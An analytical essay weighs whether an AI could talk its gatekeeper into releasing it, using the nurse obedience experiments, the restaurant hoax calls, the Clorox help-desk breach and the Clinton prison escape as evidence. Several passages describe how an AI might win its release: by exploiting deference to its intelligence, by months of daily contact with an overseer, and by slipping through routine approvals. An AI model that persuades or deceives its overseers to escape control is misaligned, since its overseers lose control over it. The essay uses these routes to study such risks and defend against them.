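Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a teaching page on both studies, describes the first call. A man phoned a nurse on duty and introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department. None of the nurses had met him. He asked the nurse to look in the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten and give 20 mg to a patient, Mr Jones. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived in about ten minutes.

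The researchers had invented Astroten, and the pills were harmless. A hidden observer stopped any nurse who approached the patient with the medicine, so no patient took it.

Hospital rules did not allow nurses to give medication on a telephone order. Astroten was not on the ward's stock list, the dose was twice the limit on the label, and the nurse could not check that the caller was a doctor. Any one of these was a good reason to refuse, and none required special knowledge. Yet 95 per cent of the nurses obeyed (95 per cent confidence interval: 77 to almost 100 per cent). Only one asked who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward. According to *Power*, an article in the Dutch psychology magazine Spiegeloog, most neither objected nor tried to delay.

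The researchers interviewed each nurse within about half an hour. About half of the 21 who obeyed said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had noticed, but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. People who have just learned that they nearly gave an overdose may not describe their reasons accurately, so these proportions are only rough.

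### What other nurses expected to do

Hofling and his colleagues also described the situation in writing to 21 student nurses and 12 graduate nurses at another hospital, and asked what they would do. All the students and ten of the graduates, 94 per cent of the whole group, said they would refuse. Of the nurses who received the call, 5 per cent refused. The gap is wider than the one at Twente, where academics predicted that almost none of them would give a stranger their key.

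The questionnaire probably produced part of the gap. About half of the telephoned nurses missed the overdose, but someone who reads about both the order and the limit on the label is unlikely to miss it. Inattention cannot explain the whole gap, though, because roughly ten nurses noticed the overdose and went ahead, while at most one noticed it and refused. The respondents were also mostly students, with no impatient doctor on the line, and they may have given the answer they thought a good nurse should give. The gap for experienced nurses is probably smaller than 89 points, but nobody has measured it properly.

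People seem to underestimate how likely they are to obey, even when they know how others behaved. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, a researcher ordered volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In the best-known version, 65 per cent continued to the maximum shock. Simply Psychology summarises a study by Mazzocco and colleagues (2025), who asked 414 adults what they would have done. They expected to obey much less than Milgram's volunteers had, and less than they expected others to. Telling half of them about the 65 per cent did not significantly change their predictions about themselves.

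If the same is true of gatekeepers, hearing that other resolute people have released the AI will do little to weaken a new player's belief that he can "always just say no".

### The order for Valium

Rank and Jacobson thought that Hofling's nurses had been in an unusual position, so they made three changes to try to bring the call closer to everyday hospital practice.

| | Hofling and colleagues (1966) | Rank and Jacobson (1977) |
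|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor the nurses had never met | The name of a real doctor they knew |
| Drug | Unfamiliar (Astroten) | Familiar (Valium, a sedative) |
| Advice | Nobody at hand to ask | Colleagues free to discuss the order |
| Ready to give the overdose | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| 95% interval | 77–100% | 1–35% |

The samples are small, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Rank and Jacobson changed all three features at once, so their result cannot show how much each one mattered. Interviews from the first experiment and some later studies give a few hints.

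Knowledge of the drug would have helped both groups of nurses who obeyed Dr Smith. A nurse who gives Valium regularly knows the usual dose and is likely to notice an order for far too much without studying the label. The nurse also has less reason to suppose that the doctor knows something about the drug that makes the dose safe. With Astroten, the nurses had only the label as a reason to doubt the doctor's order.

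The effect of being able to consult colleagues is harder to judge. Hofling planned to end the call if a nurse went to get advice, but almost none did. In the second experiment colleagues were around, and a nurse could mention the odd order to one of them without formally challenging the doctor. A colleague who is not on the telephone and has not been asked to hurry may also see the problem sooner.

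Having colleagues present does not always stop people from following a wrong order. Simply Psychology describes a simulation by Delaloye and colleagues (2020) in which 48 teams tried to resuscitate a child while someone playing a senior physician gave an incorrect drug order. Twenty-four teams followed it. Teams were more likely to follow the order if their members challenged one another poorly or if the physician was more domineering. In another simulation, Violato and colleagues (2022) had 59 students of respiratory therapy and paramedicine watch a supposed senior anaesthetist repeatedly fail to insert a breathing tube. Twenty-one of the students did not challenge him directly.

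Compliance fell even though the change of caller should, if anything, have raised it. A doctor whose name the nurses knew had a better claim to give orders than a stranger did, and would be more awkward to offend. Familiarity with the drug and the chance to talk to colleagues therefore probably had a strong effect together. Alternatively, knowing the doctor may have helped the nurses to refuse, because they could tell that the order was out of character or felt able to question someone they worked with.

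The two experiments were also 11 years apart, and nurses may have become less deferential in that time. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because people still showed strong obedience to authority in much later experiments. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports a milder version of Milgram's procedure in which 36 of 40 people in the standard role pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts.

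The two hospital experiments point in opposite directions on claim B, that a persuader can talk round most committed people in one conversation. Nurses in both experiments received the same kind of improper order, but far more than half complied in one and far fewer than half in the other. "Committed gatekeepers" may therefore have no single compliance rate to estimate.

The AI-box game resembles the first experiment in two of the three respects. The gatekeeper may not consult anyone, and an AI much more intelligent than its overseer could make technical claims that the overseer could not check. In a real laboratory, the overseer would have colleagues to consult unless somebody chose to do without them.

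### Police calls to restaurants

The hospital experiments had an observer ready to step in, but there was no such safeguard in a long series of hoax calls to American restaurants. A man posing as a police officer accused an employee of theft or some other offence, then persuaded managers to detain and strip-search the employee. In some cases he persuaded people to commit sexual assault. Prosecutors tried a man for one of these calls, but a jury acquitted him, and nobody has established who the caller was.

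*McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn, Donna J. Summers, and Kim Dockery* (Acree, 2009), a Kentucky Court of Appeals ruling, dates the calls to between 1994 and 2004. The ruling describes one of the last, a call of more than three hours to a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, on 9 April 2004. Following the caller's instructions, an assistant manager searched an 18-year-old employee and took away her clothes. A second assistant manager came and went without stopping it.

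The caller then asked for a man to guard the employee. The assistant manager fetched a cook, who spoke to the caller for several minutes. He told the assistant manager bluntly that the situation was unacceptable and went back to work without alerting anyone. She then sent for her fiancé, who obeyed the caller for nearly two hours and sexually assaulted the employee. The call ended only after she handed the phone to a maintenance worker, who decided with several other employees that the caller was a fraud.

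The expert witnesses agreed that people had complied because of a strong instinct to obey perceived authority. That may explain why the assistant manager and her fiancé obeyed, but the cook and the maintenance worker refused the same caller, who claimed the same authority. One difference is that these two arrived late and saw at once what was going on, whereas the assistant manager had agreed to it one step at a time. But the fiancé, who also arrived late, obeyed.

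The caller kept going until somebody saw through him, so this call was bound to include at least one refusal and doesn't show that half of all people refuse. Colleagues ended other calls too. At an Idaho pizza parlour in 1999, one walked in and confronted the caller, and at a Florida grocery store in 2003, the search stopped when another manager came into the office for some keys.

There is hardly any record of managers who refused from the start. A manager who hung up on a strange call had little reason to tell the police, and there were no grounds for a lawsuit. Even the number of successes is uncertain. Acree counts more than 30 at McDonald's restaurants alone. A commonly repeated total is just over 70 reported calls in 30 states. Wolfson (2007), covering the trial for a newspaper in *Ogborn gets $6.1 million in strip-search lawsuit*, reported that the caller fooled managers at as many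 as 160 restaurants and other stores.

Acree says many of the calls succeeded but does not give the total number of attempts. If 160 calls succeeded out of 320, half of the managers gave in. If the caller made 16,000, or between four and five a day for ten years, only 1 per cent did. According to Overlawyered, a legal commentary blog, he would ring dozens of restaurants until somebody believed him. Taken literally, that means a success rate of about 4 per cent at most, but the blog does not explain how this is known.

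These calls therefore provide no evidence for claim B. They do show that a persistent caller can find people who will do things that almost everyone expects they would refuse to do, even if most of his calls fail.

### Setting one duty against another

Claim A requires people who had committed to refusing and then gave in. The nurses come closer to this than the hospital staff who clicked on phishing links or the academics who gave up their keys. They worked under definite rules, and the ten or so who noticed the overdose knew they were about to exceed the limit on the label, so in that sense they made a knowing release. But they wrongly believed that the caller was a doctor and that a doctor's dose must be safe, which makes theirs a mixed case.

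It is also doubtful that the nurses were strongly committed to the rule against telephone orders. They said that doctors habitually broke it and that a nurse who insisted on it could expect trouble. When a rule is routinely broken in ordinary cases, another breach gives little warning of danger. The dose limit on the label was a more serious safeguard, but about half of the nurses who obeyed never noticed that the order exceeded it.

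The restaurant managers' commitment is even harder to establish, because it is disputed whether the Mount Washington staff knew the rule against searches. In a statement published as ABC News' *McDonald's Response*, McDonald's quoted a passage from its operations manual that forbids staff to search anyone under any circumstances and states that no genuine police force would ask them to. The company said it had given managers guidance about hoax calls several times before the 2004 incident. But the court held that the evidence supported the conclusion that management knew about the hoaxes and deliberately did not train or warn its restaurants.

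The fiancé went to prison and the assistant manager entered a plea to a misdemeanour, so believing the caller was a policeman did not fully excuse them. But the jury also awarded the assistant manager damages from McDonald's because the company had failed to warn her about the hoax.

In both cases the caller relied on a second duty that conflicted with the first. Nurses have to follow the rules on medication, but they also have to carry out doctors' orders. McDonald's had trained its staff to cooperate with the police. Someone who obeys such a caller may feel dutiful throughout, since doctors and police officers can often tell others which rules apply. The caller only has to seem entitled to make an exception, so he doesn't need to argue that the rule is wrong or wear down anybody's resolve.

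Other research supports the idea that this apparent entitlement matters. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, in which 43.6 per cent of 740 participants obeyed to the end. Obedience depended on, among other things, how legitimate, consistent and directive the experimenter was and whether other people pressed the participant to disobey. *Shock Treatment*, which restaged Milgram's study, also found that some people complied and others resisted, and linked their choice to which of the competing sides they identified with.

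The AI in Yudkowsky's game has no such entitlement, because it is the prisoner and the gatekeeper's whole task is to distrust its requests. The AI could lie about a message from the laboratory's director, but the gatekeeper has sole authority over the release, so there is no superior to impersonate. The hospital and restaurant cases are therefore weak evidence about the game, but better evidence about real organisations, where most gatekeepers have a boss.

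One part of the nurses' reasoning might still carry over to the game. Those who noticed the overdose deferred to the doctor's knowledge as well as his rank, because they supposed he knew more about the drug than was printed on the label. A gatekeeper who believes the AI is far more intelligent than any human could likewise defer to it when its argument for release seems wrong but is hard to refute. The nurses in Rank and Jacobson's study understood the drug and were much less willing to defer.

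An organisation can guard against false authority with a rule that covers the person most likely to demand an exception. The passage in the McDonald's manual does this by naming the police, and a help desk can do it by requiring the same identity check from a caller who claims to be an executive. The people who answer the telephone also have to know the rule. Overlawyered's *Bizarre Hoaxes On Restaurants Trigger Lawsuits* (2004) collected press reports about the hoax from late February to early April 2004, including one about an industry warning to restaurants. The latest report appeared five days before the Mount Washington call.

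## The calls to Clorox's help desk

Clorox, an American maker of bleach and other household products, required help desk agents to check every caller's identity before resetting a password. On 11 August 2023, someone who did not work for Clorox phoned the desk several times, asked for resets and got them. Clorox says no agent checked the caller's identity, and it is suing Cognizant, the IT contractor that ran the desk, for $380 million.

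Most public information about the calls comes from the partly redacted, 19-page complaint that Clorox filed in a California court in July 2025. In March 2026 a judge let most of the suit go ahead without deciding whether the complaint's allegations are true.

### What Clorox alleges

Cognizant had run the help desk since 2013. Employees called the desk when they lost a password or had trouble logging in. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) describes the procedure that Clorox says it gave the agents. They had to send anyone who wanted a new password to MyID, a tool that verified employees and let them reset the password themselves. If MyID was not working, the agent could reset the password, but only after asking for the caller's MyID user name and their manager's name. The agent then had to email the employee and the manager about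 the reset.

Clorox says it introduced this version in January 2023 and that its service desk manager met Cognizant's team leaders every week. According to CSO Online's *Clorox sues Cognizant for $380M over alleged helpdesk failures in cyberattack*, the complaint also quotes a Cognizant team leader confirming in February that the training was complete: "Educated the team."

The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* gives the fullest account of the calls. The caller first asked for a new password for one employee's account with Okta, a service that manages logins. The agent told the caller to connect to Clorox's private network, but the caller had no password for that either, so the agent reset both. In one transcript the caller says, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," and the agent answers, "Oh, ok. Ok. So let me provide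 the password to you, ok?"

The caller then reported a problem with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code sent to a phone. The agent reset that too. The caller had it reset again in a second call and got another Okta reset in a third. An agent also changed the phone number that received the employee's login codes.

Once inside the network, the intruder found an employee in IT security and phoned the desk twice more to have that person's authentication reset. This second account had privileged access. The intruder made at least five calls in one day, and Clorox says the desk never asked for proof of identity. It also says nobody sent the emails that should have alerted the first employee and the manager.

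Clorox says it noticed the intruder within three hours but had to shut down its systems, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. Of the $380 million, about $49 million is for repairs and most of the rest is lost business. Clorox blames the damage on both the calls and Cognizant's response to the intrusion. It accuses Cognizant, for example, of delaying containment by eight hours by supplying wrong lists of network addresses. Insurers have since paid Clorox $100 million.

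### What is established

Neither side disputes that an attack took place or that Cognizant ran the help desk. Clorox told federal regulators about the attack in August 2023, and its products became scarce in shops. Many reports connect the caller to Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for deceiving help desks, but SecurityWeek's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for $380 Million Over 2023 Hack* notes that nobody has confirmed the link.

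In a statement printed in CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, a Cognizant spokesman said that Clorox had hired Cognizant for "a narrow scope of help desk services which Cognizant reasonably performed". He added that Cognizant did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity, and called Clorox's defences inept. The statement does not mention the calls or whether the agents checked anyone's identity.

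Cognizant may be right to criticise Clorox's defences. If the complaint is right, an intruder with one employee's login reached a privileged account on the same day, and Clorox then had to stop its factories. The harm from wrongly giving out a password depends on what it gives access to, and Cognizant says that was Clorox's responsibility. But weak defences would not make the resets reasonable, and both companies could be at fault.

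The recordings of the calls could settle much of the dispute. So far the public has only three partial transcripts, which Clorox selected. Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering specialist not involved in the case, told Reuters in a story carried by Carrier Management that a fair assessment would need the full transcripts.

Atkins (2026), in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, reports that the judge dismissed the claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit proceed. The law firm Hunton explains in *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* that the 2013 contract capped the damages Clorox could claim, with an exception for gross negligence. The court declined to strike out the $380 million claim and treated password resets as a critical security function rather than routine administration.

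At this stage of a case, a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. The ruling therefore means that the resets could count as gross negligence if they went unchecked, but it does not establish that they did. The dismissed claim also does not show that Cognizant trained its agents, since a company can be wrong about its own training without lying about it. Hunton describes the litigation as ongoing.

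### A rule that nobody applied

On paper, this rule was a better commitment than most in the earlier cases. Like the Twente warning to verify all requests, it applied to every caller, so agents did not have to suspect anyone to follow it.

If the complaint is accurate, though, the caller never had to overcome the rule. In the published exchange, the caller mentions a problem and the agent solves it, with no argument or threat and hardly even a story. Reynolds said that if the callers only had to ask, it was negligence, not social engineering. That goes slightly too far, since the caller was still pretending to be an employee and the agents presumably believed it. The release therefore still involved deception, though very little.

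The number of calls also suggests that the desk had stopped applying the rule before the intruder phoned. If agents normally checked nine callers in ten, and each call was independent, the chance of five unchecked calls in a row would be 1 in 100,000. If they checked only half, it would be 1 in 32. The calls may not have been independent, since the intruder could have reached the same careless agent more than once. The intruder may also have tried other agents who did ask for proof, and Clorox had little reason to dwell on those calls in a complaint. If neither happened, the desk can't have been checking many callers.

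Such a rule can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. Nearly everyone who phones a company's help desk works there, so an agent who skips the check is almost always right about the caller and gets a grateful colleague off the phone sooner. In *2026 Verizon DBIR* (Ucar, 2026), the head of Keepnet, which sells phishing simulations, argues that a desk judged on how quickly it solves problems will not slow down for an awkward check. The nurses who took telephone orders from an unknown doctor similarly said that doctors on their wards broke the rule all the time.

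It is also possible that the agents who answered the phone never learned the rule, even though Cognizant had committed to following it. "Educated the team" could describe a training course or a forwarded email. SecurityInfoWatch's *Clorox Lawsuit Underscores the Legal Risks in Cybersecurity Outsourcing* (2025), by the lawyer Marcus Burnside, points out that outsiders cannot tell whether Cognizant had a way to implement Clorox's new procedures, or whether Clorox had a way to make sure that it did.

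The case therefore cannot support claim A, which requires a gatekeeper who had really committed to refusing. It does show that a written rule is poor evidence that anyone is committed to following it. This kind of failure could hardly occur in the AI-box game, where the gatekeeper spends at least two hours thinking about a single request, but it could easily happen to an overseer who approves hundreds of routine requests a week, almost all of them harmless.

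### How often such calls succeed

The Clorox case is well known because the calls worked, so it doesn't show how often calls to help desks fail. Security companies publish figures that seem to fill this gap, but one is 11 per cent, another about 2 per cent and a third, in effect, 100 per cent. They differ mainly because each company uses a different denominator. The table shows how the events at Clorox would count towards three such rates.

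| Rate | Divided by | What Clorox would add |
|---|---|---|
| Per call | All calls, including failures | At least five successes and an unknown number of failures |
| Per organisation | All organisations that someone tried to enter | One success, however many calls it took |
| Among known breaches | All breaches that somebody investigated | One breach that began with a phone call |

The 11 per cent is a share of known breaches and comes from *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Mandiant, a Google-owned company that firms call in after an intrusion. Of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 where it could identify how the intruder got in, 11 per cent began with voice phishing, or phishing by telephone. Voice phishing ranked second, behind the exploitation of software flaws at 32 per cent. Email phishing had fallen to 6 per cent, from 22 per cent in 2022. The calls went to ordinary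 employees as well as to help desks.

Every one of those intrusions succeeded, so the 11 per cent doesn't show how often calls fail. It also doesn't show that a call is about twice as likely to work as an email, because that depends on how many of each criminals attempted. If they sent 1,000 phishing emails for every call, a single call would be about 1,800 times as likely as a single email to end in one of Mandiant's investigations.

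Even the share of breaches attributed to each kind of deception depends on which breaches are counted. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on more than 22,000 breaches from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces and insurers. It attributes 16 per cent of breaches to phishing and 6 per cent to pretexting, in which the attacker builds trust with an invented story, often by phone. Mandiant ranks the two the other way round, but the categories do not match exactly, since pretexting can also happen by email, and the two companies see different victims.

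Verizon also collects results from simulated attacks, which do include failed attempts. In its summary, Verizon reports that the median success rate was 40 per cent higher for simulations by voice and text message than for those by email. Ucar, whose company supplied some of the data, quotes the underlying figures from the full report as 1.4 per cent for email and "closer to 2 percent" for phones. The gap is about half a percentage point, and the phone figure comes from only 35 campaigns.

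Ucar concludes that, all else being equal, the typical employee is about 40 per cent more likely to fall for a call than for an email. But other things were probably not equal, because the phone and email campaigns may have involved different companies and stories. The 2 per cent also combines calls with text messages, so the rate for calls alone could be higher or lower.

Both medians are far below the rates in the earlier experiments. At the Californian medical centre, for example, 12.7 per cent of emails led to a click, and at Twente 40 per cent of unwarned staff installed a caller's software. A median over campaigns gives a small, easy test the same weight as a large, difficult one. If a campaign counts people who never picked up the phone, its rate will understate how often callers succeed once someone answers.

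The third figure comes from Stephanie Carruthers, who leads simulated attacks for IBM. Clients hire her team to phone their help desks and try to get a password reset by impersonating an employee. Kosinski, in *Scam (increasingly) likely*, quotes her as saying that this has worked "every single time". She is counting tests of whole organisations, and she does not say how many there were. If all of five tests succeeded, the true success rate could still be as low as 48 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent interval. If all of 50 succeeded, it could be as low as 93 per cent. IBM sells these tests, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

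Her claim can still be true alongside the 2 per cent figure. Repetition is part of the explanation, since a tester who may phone again needs only one agent to give in. However, a caller with a 2 per cent chance on each call would need 35 calls for an even chance of success and 149 for a 95 per cent chance, and testers seem unlikely to phone one help desk that often.

The rest of the explanation must be that skilled callers succeed much more often with help desks than standard simulations do with staff in general. An agent's job is to reset passwords for people who cannot log in, whereas an accountant who gets an odd call can hang up. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that agents give in on 30 per cent of calls and a tester can make ten calls to each organisation. The tester will get into 97 per cent of organisations, and will have a better than even chance of getting into all of the first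 20. A desk could therefore refuse most calls and still fail nearly every test.

All three figures are therefore compatible. Only the rate per call, 2 per cent, bears on claim B, that most committed gatekeepers give way in a single conversation, and it is far below a majority. But the simulations are mostly evidence about deceived staff, many of whom may never have accepted a relevant rule. Carruthers's record is better evidence about how secure a network is than about how well the typical agent can refuse.

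### Taking the decision away from the agent

Companies have responded to these attacks partly by training agents, but a check can easily fail if the agent has to remember to start it. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), a press release, describes tests in which help desk agents often sense that something is wrong, but the caller keeps the conversation moving so fast that nobody starts verification. Training also conflicts with the purpose of the job, since companies choose and pay these agents to be helpful.

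Carruthers recommends combining several proofs of identity, such as a company code word that changes regularly, confirmation from the caller's manager, and a one-time code sent to a device that the employee registered beforehand. She warns against relying on any single proof. Her team talked somebody into revealing a client's rotating code word. Every employee who knows a code word becomes another gatekeeper who can give it away. Callers would find it harder to get a one-time code from an agent who never sees it.

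Prabhjyot Kaur, an analyst quoted by CSO Online, suggests that a supervisor should also have to approve each reset. If the agent and the supervisor each gave in to 30 per cent of false requests, and decided independently, only 9 per cent would get past both. A caller who could try ten times would still have a 61 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The second approval would help even less if supervisors assumed that the agent had already done the check.

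Clorox had tried to take the decision away from its agents by sending callers to the MyID tool. But if the complaint is right, agents could still reset passwords by hand without it, so the procedure depended on them choosing to follow it. A stricter system would block resets until MyID or a registered device had confirmed the caller's identity, even if the agent believed the caller or had forgotten the rule.

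Companies can also limit the damage from a mistaken reset by giving each account only the access its owner needs, as *M-Trends 2026* recommends (Kutscher, 2026). These measures still leave some decisions to human judgement, because someone must be able to help an employee who has lost both the password and the registered phone. The company can give that power to a few people who rarely handle such requests and have time to insist on meeting the employee in person.

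## Prison workers who helped two inmates escape

The callers who deceived nurses, restaurant managers and help desk agents all pretended to be someone else. Prisoners can't do that with the staff who guard them, and the staff are trained to expect manipulation. Even so, two employees of the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York, helped the convicted murderers Richard Matt and David Sweat escape on the night of 5 June 2015. One of the employees, Joyce Mitchell, knew that the men were breaking out and kept bringing them tools. She is closer than anyone in the earlier cases to an AI-box gatekeeper who gives in, although she refused the men's last request.

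### How the men got out

Mitchell supervised the prison's tailor shop, where both inmates worked. The other employee, Gene Palmer, was an officer with 27 years' service who worked on their cell block. Catherine Leahy Scott, the state's Inspector General, published a 150-page report on the escape in June 2016. It drew on more than 175 interviews, including some with Sweat and Mitchell, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Ten Years Later*. Sweat and Mitchell both had reasons to slant their accounts, and Matt was dead by then.

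According to KREM's *5 ways inmates escaped 'Little Siberia' prison*, which summarises the report, the men began planning in January 2015. They used hacksaw blades from Mitchell to cut through the steel back walls of their cells. Sweat then spent his nights in the tunnels below, looking for a way out and cutting through pipes. Around midnight on 5 June, the two climbed out of a manhole a block from the prison wall.

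Sweat was out of his cell on about 85 nights. Virtanen (2016) reports in *Upstate prison escapees had plans to go to Mexico* that officers should have made more than 400 checks in that time, and that any one of them, done properly, would have exposed him. Sweat mostly stayed in when he did not know the officers on duty, so the lapses were not random. If officers had done even one check in 100 properly, at random, he would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of getting past all 400. Officers also searched Matt's cell on 21 March and missed a hole in the wall measuring 18½ by 14½ inches, according to WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016).

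### From a phone call to hacksaw blades

WTKR's *Ex-prison worker Joyce Mitchell’s confession* (2015) sets out in order Mitchell's statements to the police about her part. She said Matt talked to her every day, treated her with respect and "made me feel special". Within a month he asked her to phone his daughter and ask whether a painting had arrived. Mitchell made the call, knowing it was wrong, and later exchanged text messages with the daughter.

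In November she asked Matt, who was known in the prison for his art, to paint her children as a present for her husband. In return she agreed to buy him boxing gloves. She also gave him two pairs of glasses with built-in lights, which he said he and Sweat wanted for painting at night. She brought in brownies, cookies and other food.

By her account, Matt first told her he wanted the hacksaw blades to make frames. Then she noticed he was coming to work tired, and after a couple of days he admitted that he and Sweat had cut holes in their cells and were going down to the pipes. He said they were getting out and the three of them would be together. She bought batteries for the lighted glasses around this time and kept supplying tools.

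ABC7 News adds that when Matt asked for blades a second time, he also asked for two chisels and a punch, and that Mitchell hid blades in hamburger meat, which she froze and took to work. The Inspector General counted six blades in all. WTSP reports that Mitchell got them through the front gate because nobody searched her bag, although the rules required it. She also smuggled in a road atlas and phoned about rental cabins in Vermont where the men might hide.

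Matt may not have planned these steps from the start. The first favours came before January 2015, when the men began to plot, and perhaps he only wanted news of his daughter. Charles Guess, the police major who led the manhunt, told A&E that the men raised the idea of escaping after cultivating Mitchell for many months. The early favours showed Matt that she would break rules for him, and Sweat remembered him saying that she would bring them whatever they wanted.

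The small favours may have changed Mitchell or only revealed what she was like before. Her colleagues already thought she was easy on inmates, but one prison worker's history can't show which explanation is right. The same problem came up with employees who repeatedly click on phishing emails. Experiments on small requests and later compliance can separate the two explanations.

Doing favours for an inmate can also trap a prison worker. Experts quoted by the Press Herald say some workers give in because an inmate threatens to report them for a rule they have already broken. There is no sign that Matt made this threat, but after the first phone call Mitchell could not easily report him without admitting what she had done.

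In her 2015 statements, Mitchell said that Matt grabbed and kissed her in April and forced her to perform a sexual act, and that she kept quiet because she feared for her husband, who also worked at the prison. Goodwin reports in *Joyce Mitchell* that she told a parole board in 2019 that Matt had threatened to kill her husband and go after her son and brother. She also denied having sex with either man, but the Inspector General described numerous sexual encounters with Matt.

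Fear may therefore explain some of what Mitchell did towards the end. It is a weaker explanation for why she supplied the first blades, because the hole in Matt's cell already existed on 21 March, before the assault she described. But the threats could have started earlier, since her account to the parole board does not date them.

### What Palmer knew

Palmer called himself a "go-to guy" for prisoners. He accepted at least ten paintings and three drawings from the two men. In exchange, he brought them art supplies, escorted Matt past the metal detectors, warned him of possible cell searches and helped the men get neighbouring cells. According to the Southeast Missourian, he also gave Sweat pliers and a screwdriver on four occasions over eight months. Palmer let Sweat onto the catwalk behind the cells to alter the wiring so that the men could cook.

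Matt also told Palmer what other prisoners were doing. The judge who sentenced Palmer said that a culture of violence had led officers to trade favours for information, but did not accept this as an excuse (CBS News' *Ex-Upstate Prison Guard Gets 6 Months For Smuggling Tools*). So Palmer could have seen some of his favours as part of keeping order, much as the nurses could see an improper dose as part of obeying doctors.

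About a week before the escape, Palmer collected a package of frozen meat from the tailor shop's freezer and passed it to Matt in his cell. *Guard says he did favors for inmates in exchange for paintings, info* (The Meridian Star, 2015) quotes his statement that he did not know the package contained blades. The district attorney believed him. The hole in Matt's cell was already at least ten weeks old, so these blades cannot have made it. Palmer's earlier favours, especially his warnings about searches, probably helped the men more than the package did.

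The table sorts the main favours by what each employee knew at the time, going by their own statements.

| Favour | What the employee believed | Kind of release |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell phones Matt's daughter | The call broke the rules but was harmless | Knowing |
| Mitchell brings the first blades | Matt would use them to make frames | Deceived about the purpose |
| Mitchell brings batteries and more tools | The men were cutting their way out | Knowing |
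| Palmer supplies pliers and a screwdriver | Sweat would use them to alter the wiring | Deceived about the purpose |
| Palmer delivers the frozen meat | The package held only food and paint | Deceived about the contents |

The Inspector General made a similar distinction, calling Mitchell's conduct "willful" and "criminal" and Palmer's "reckless". Palmer clearly knew he had broken rules, since he burned some of the paintings after the escape and hid others in the woods. He was sentenced to six months in jail. Mitchell's sentence was two years and four months to seven years in prison.

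### The car that never came

Matt had given Mitchell two pills to put her husband to sleep. The plan was that she would drive to the manhole and pick up the two men, and Matt would then kill her husband. She did not go. She told the police in 2015 that she had agreed to the plan but panicked on the night and stayed away because she loved her husband. She spent the night in hospital with what her husband took for a heart attack.

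At the parole hearing four years later, in 2019, she said she had never intended to turn up. Her earlier account is easier to believe, because in it she admitted something that counted against her, whereas at the hearing she was asking for release.

This was not the first thing she failed to do for Matt. He had asked her to call a number, pretend to work at a doctor's office and confirm an appointment, after which someone would bring her a package for him. She started to dial several times but hung up each time before it rang. She also never gave her husband the pills, and she flushed them down the toilet once the police started asking questions. Granting one request did not stop Mitchell from balking at the next, even late in the plot.

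Mitchell's refusal on the night of the escape came too late to keep the men in prison, but it left them without a car. They hid in the woods and in empty cabins. Three weeks later, a Border Patrol agent shot Matt dead about 30 miles from the prison, and two days after that a state trooper shot and captured Sweat. Mitchell could have prevented the escape by telling any colleague about the plan in the preceding months.

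In the AI-box game, the gatekeeper releases the AI in a single act, so a gatekeeper who refuses the last request wins. At Clinton, the inmates received the help they needed through several separate acts, and Mitchell had already given her share when she refused.

### How far this resembles the AI box

Matt could not get the tools himself. Apart from the threats and violence that Mitchell later described, he had conversation, a talent for painting and plenty of time to influence people who knew he was dangerous. Mitchell knew the rules and knew the men were escaping, but she helped them anyway. Her case is enough to establish claim A, that a persuader can change the minds of some people who have committed themselves to refusing, if having a duty and knowing it counts as commitment.

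Hal Finney asked whether the first AI-box players had ever really been determined to refuse. Yudkowsky's opponents volunteered because they felt sure that they could hold out, but it is harder to tell whether Mitchell was ever determined to refuse. Supervisors had been afraid to put her in the tailor shop and did so only because they were short of staff. The Inspector General found that she openly ignored supervisors while pursuing the two men. She had a clear duty but perhaps never much resolve, so her case is weak evidence about people who have both.

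The men also deceived her about what she would get in return. They talked of an idyllic beach in Mexico, according to IBTimes UK, and Matt told her he loved her, but they probably never meant to share a future with her. Sweat later told investigators that he had written her love notes merely to "placate her". Mitchell knowingly broke the rules for that future, and said she had enjoyed the attention and "the thought of a different life".

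The persuasion lasted far longer than any chat game. Matt and Mitchell had at least six months between the request for the portrait and the escape. Talking for ten minutes on each of 120 working days would add up to 20 hours, compared with about four hours for the longer of Yudkowsky's first two games. Matt could also offer real goods and make real threats, which the game's rules forbid. A real AI would not have to follow those rules, and an overseer might well work with it every day for months.

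Matt also had a choice of gatekeepers. He could try his charm on anyone he met and persist with those who responded, so the prison's security depended on its most pliable employee. With many staff, somebody could also raise the alarm, and somebody did. Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-profile Escape* reports that officials were looking into Mitchell's relationship with Sweat by February 2015 but failed to interview relevant witnesses. Sweat lost his place in the tailor shop, but Matt stayed and got Sweat to write to Mitchell.

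### How often staff help prisoners escape

Clinton had not had an escape in its 170-year history, so the case is unusual. New York had about 53,000 prisoners and 18,000 correction officers in 54 prisons in 2016, plus civilian employees such as Mitchell. It is harder to tell how unusual the case is nationally, because American prisons and jails have no common definition of an escape.

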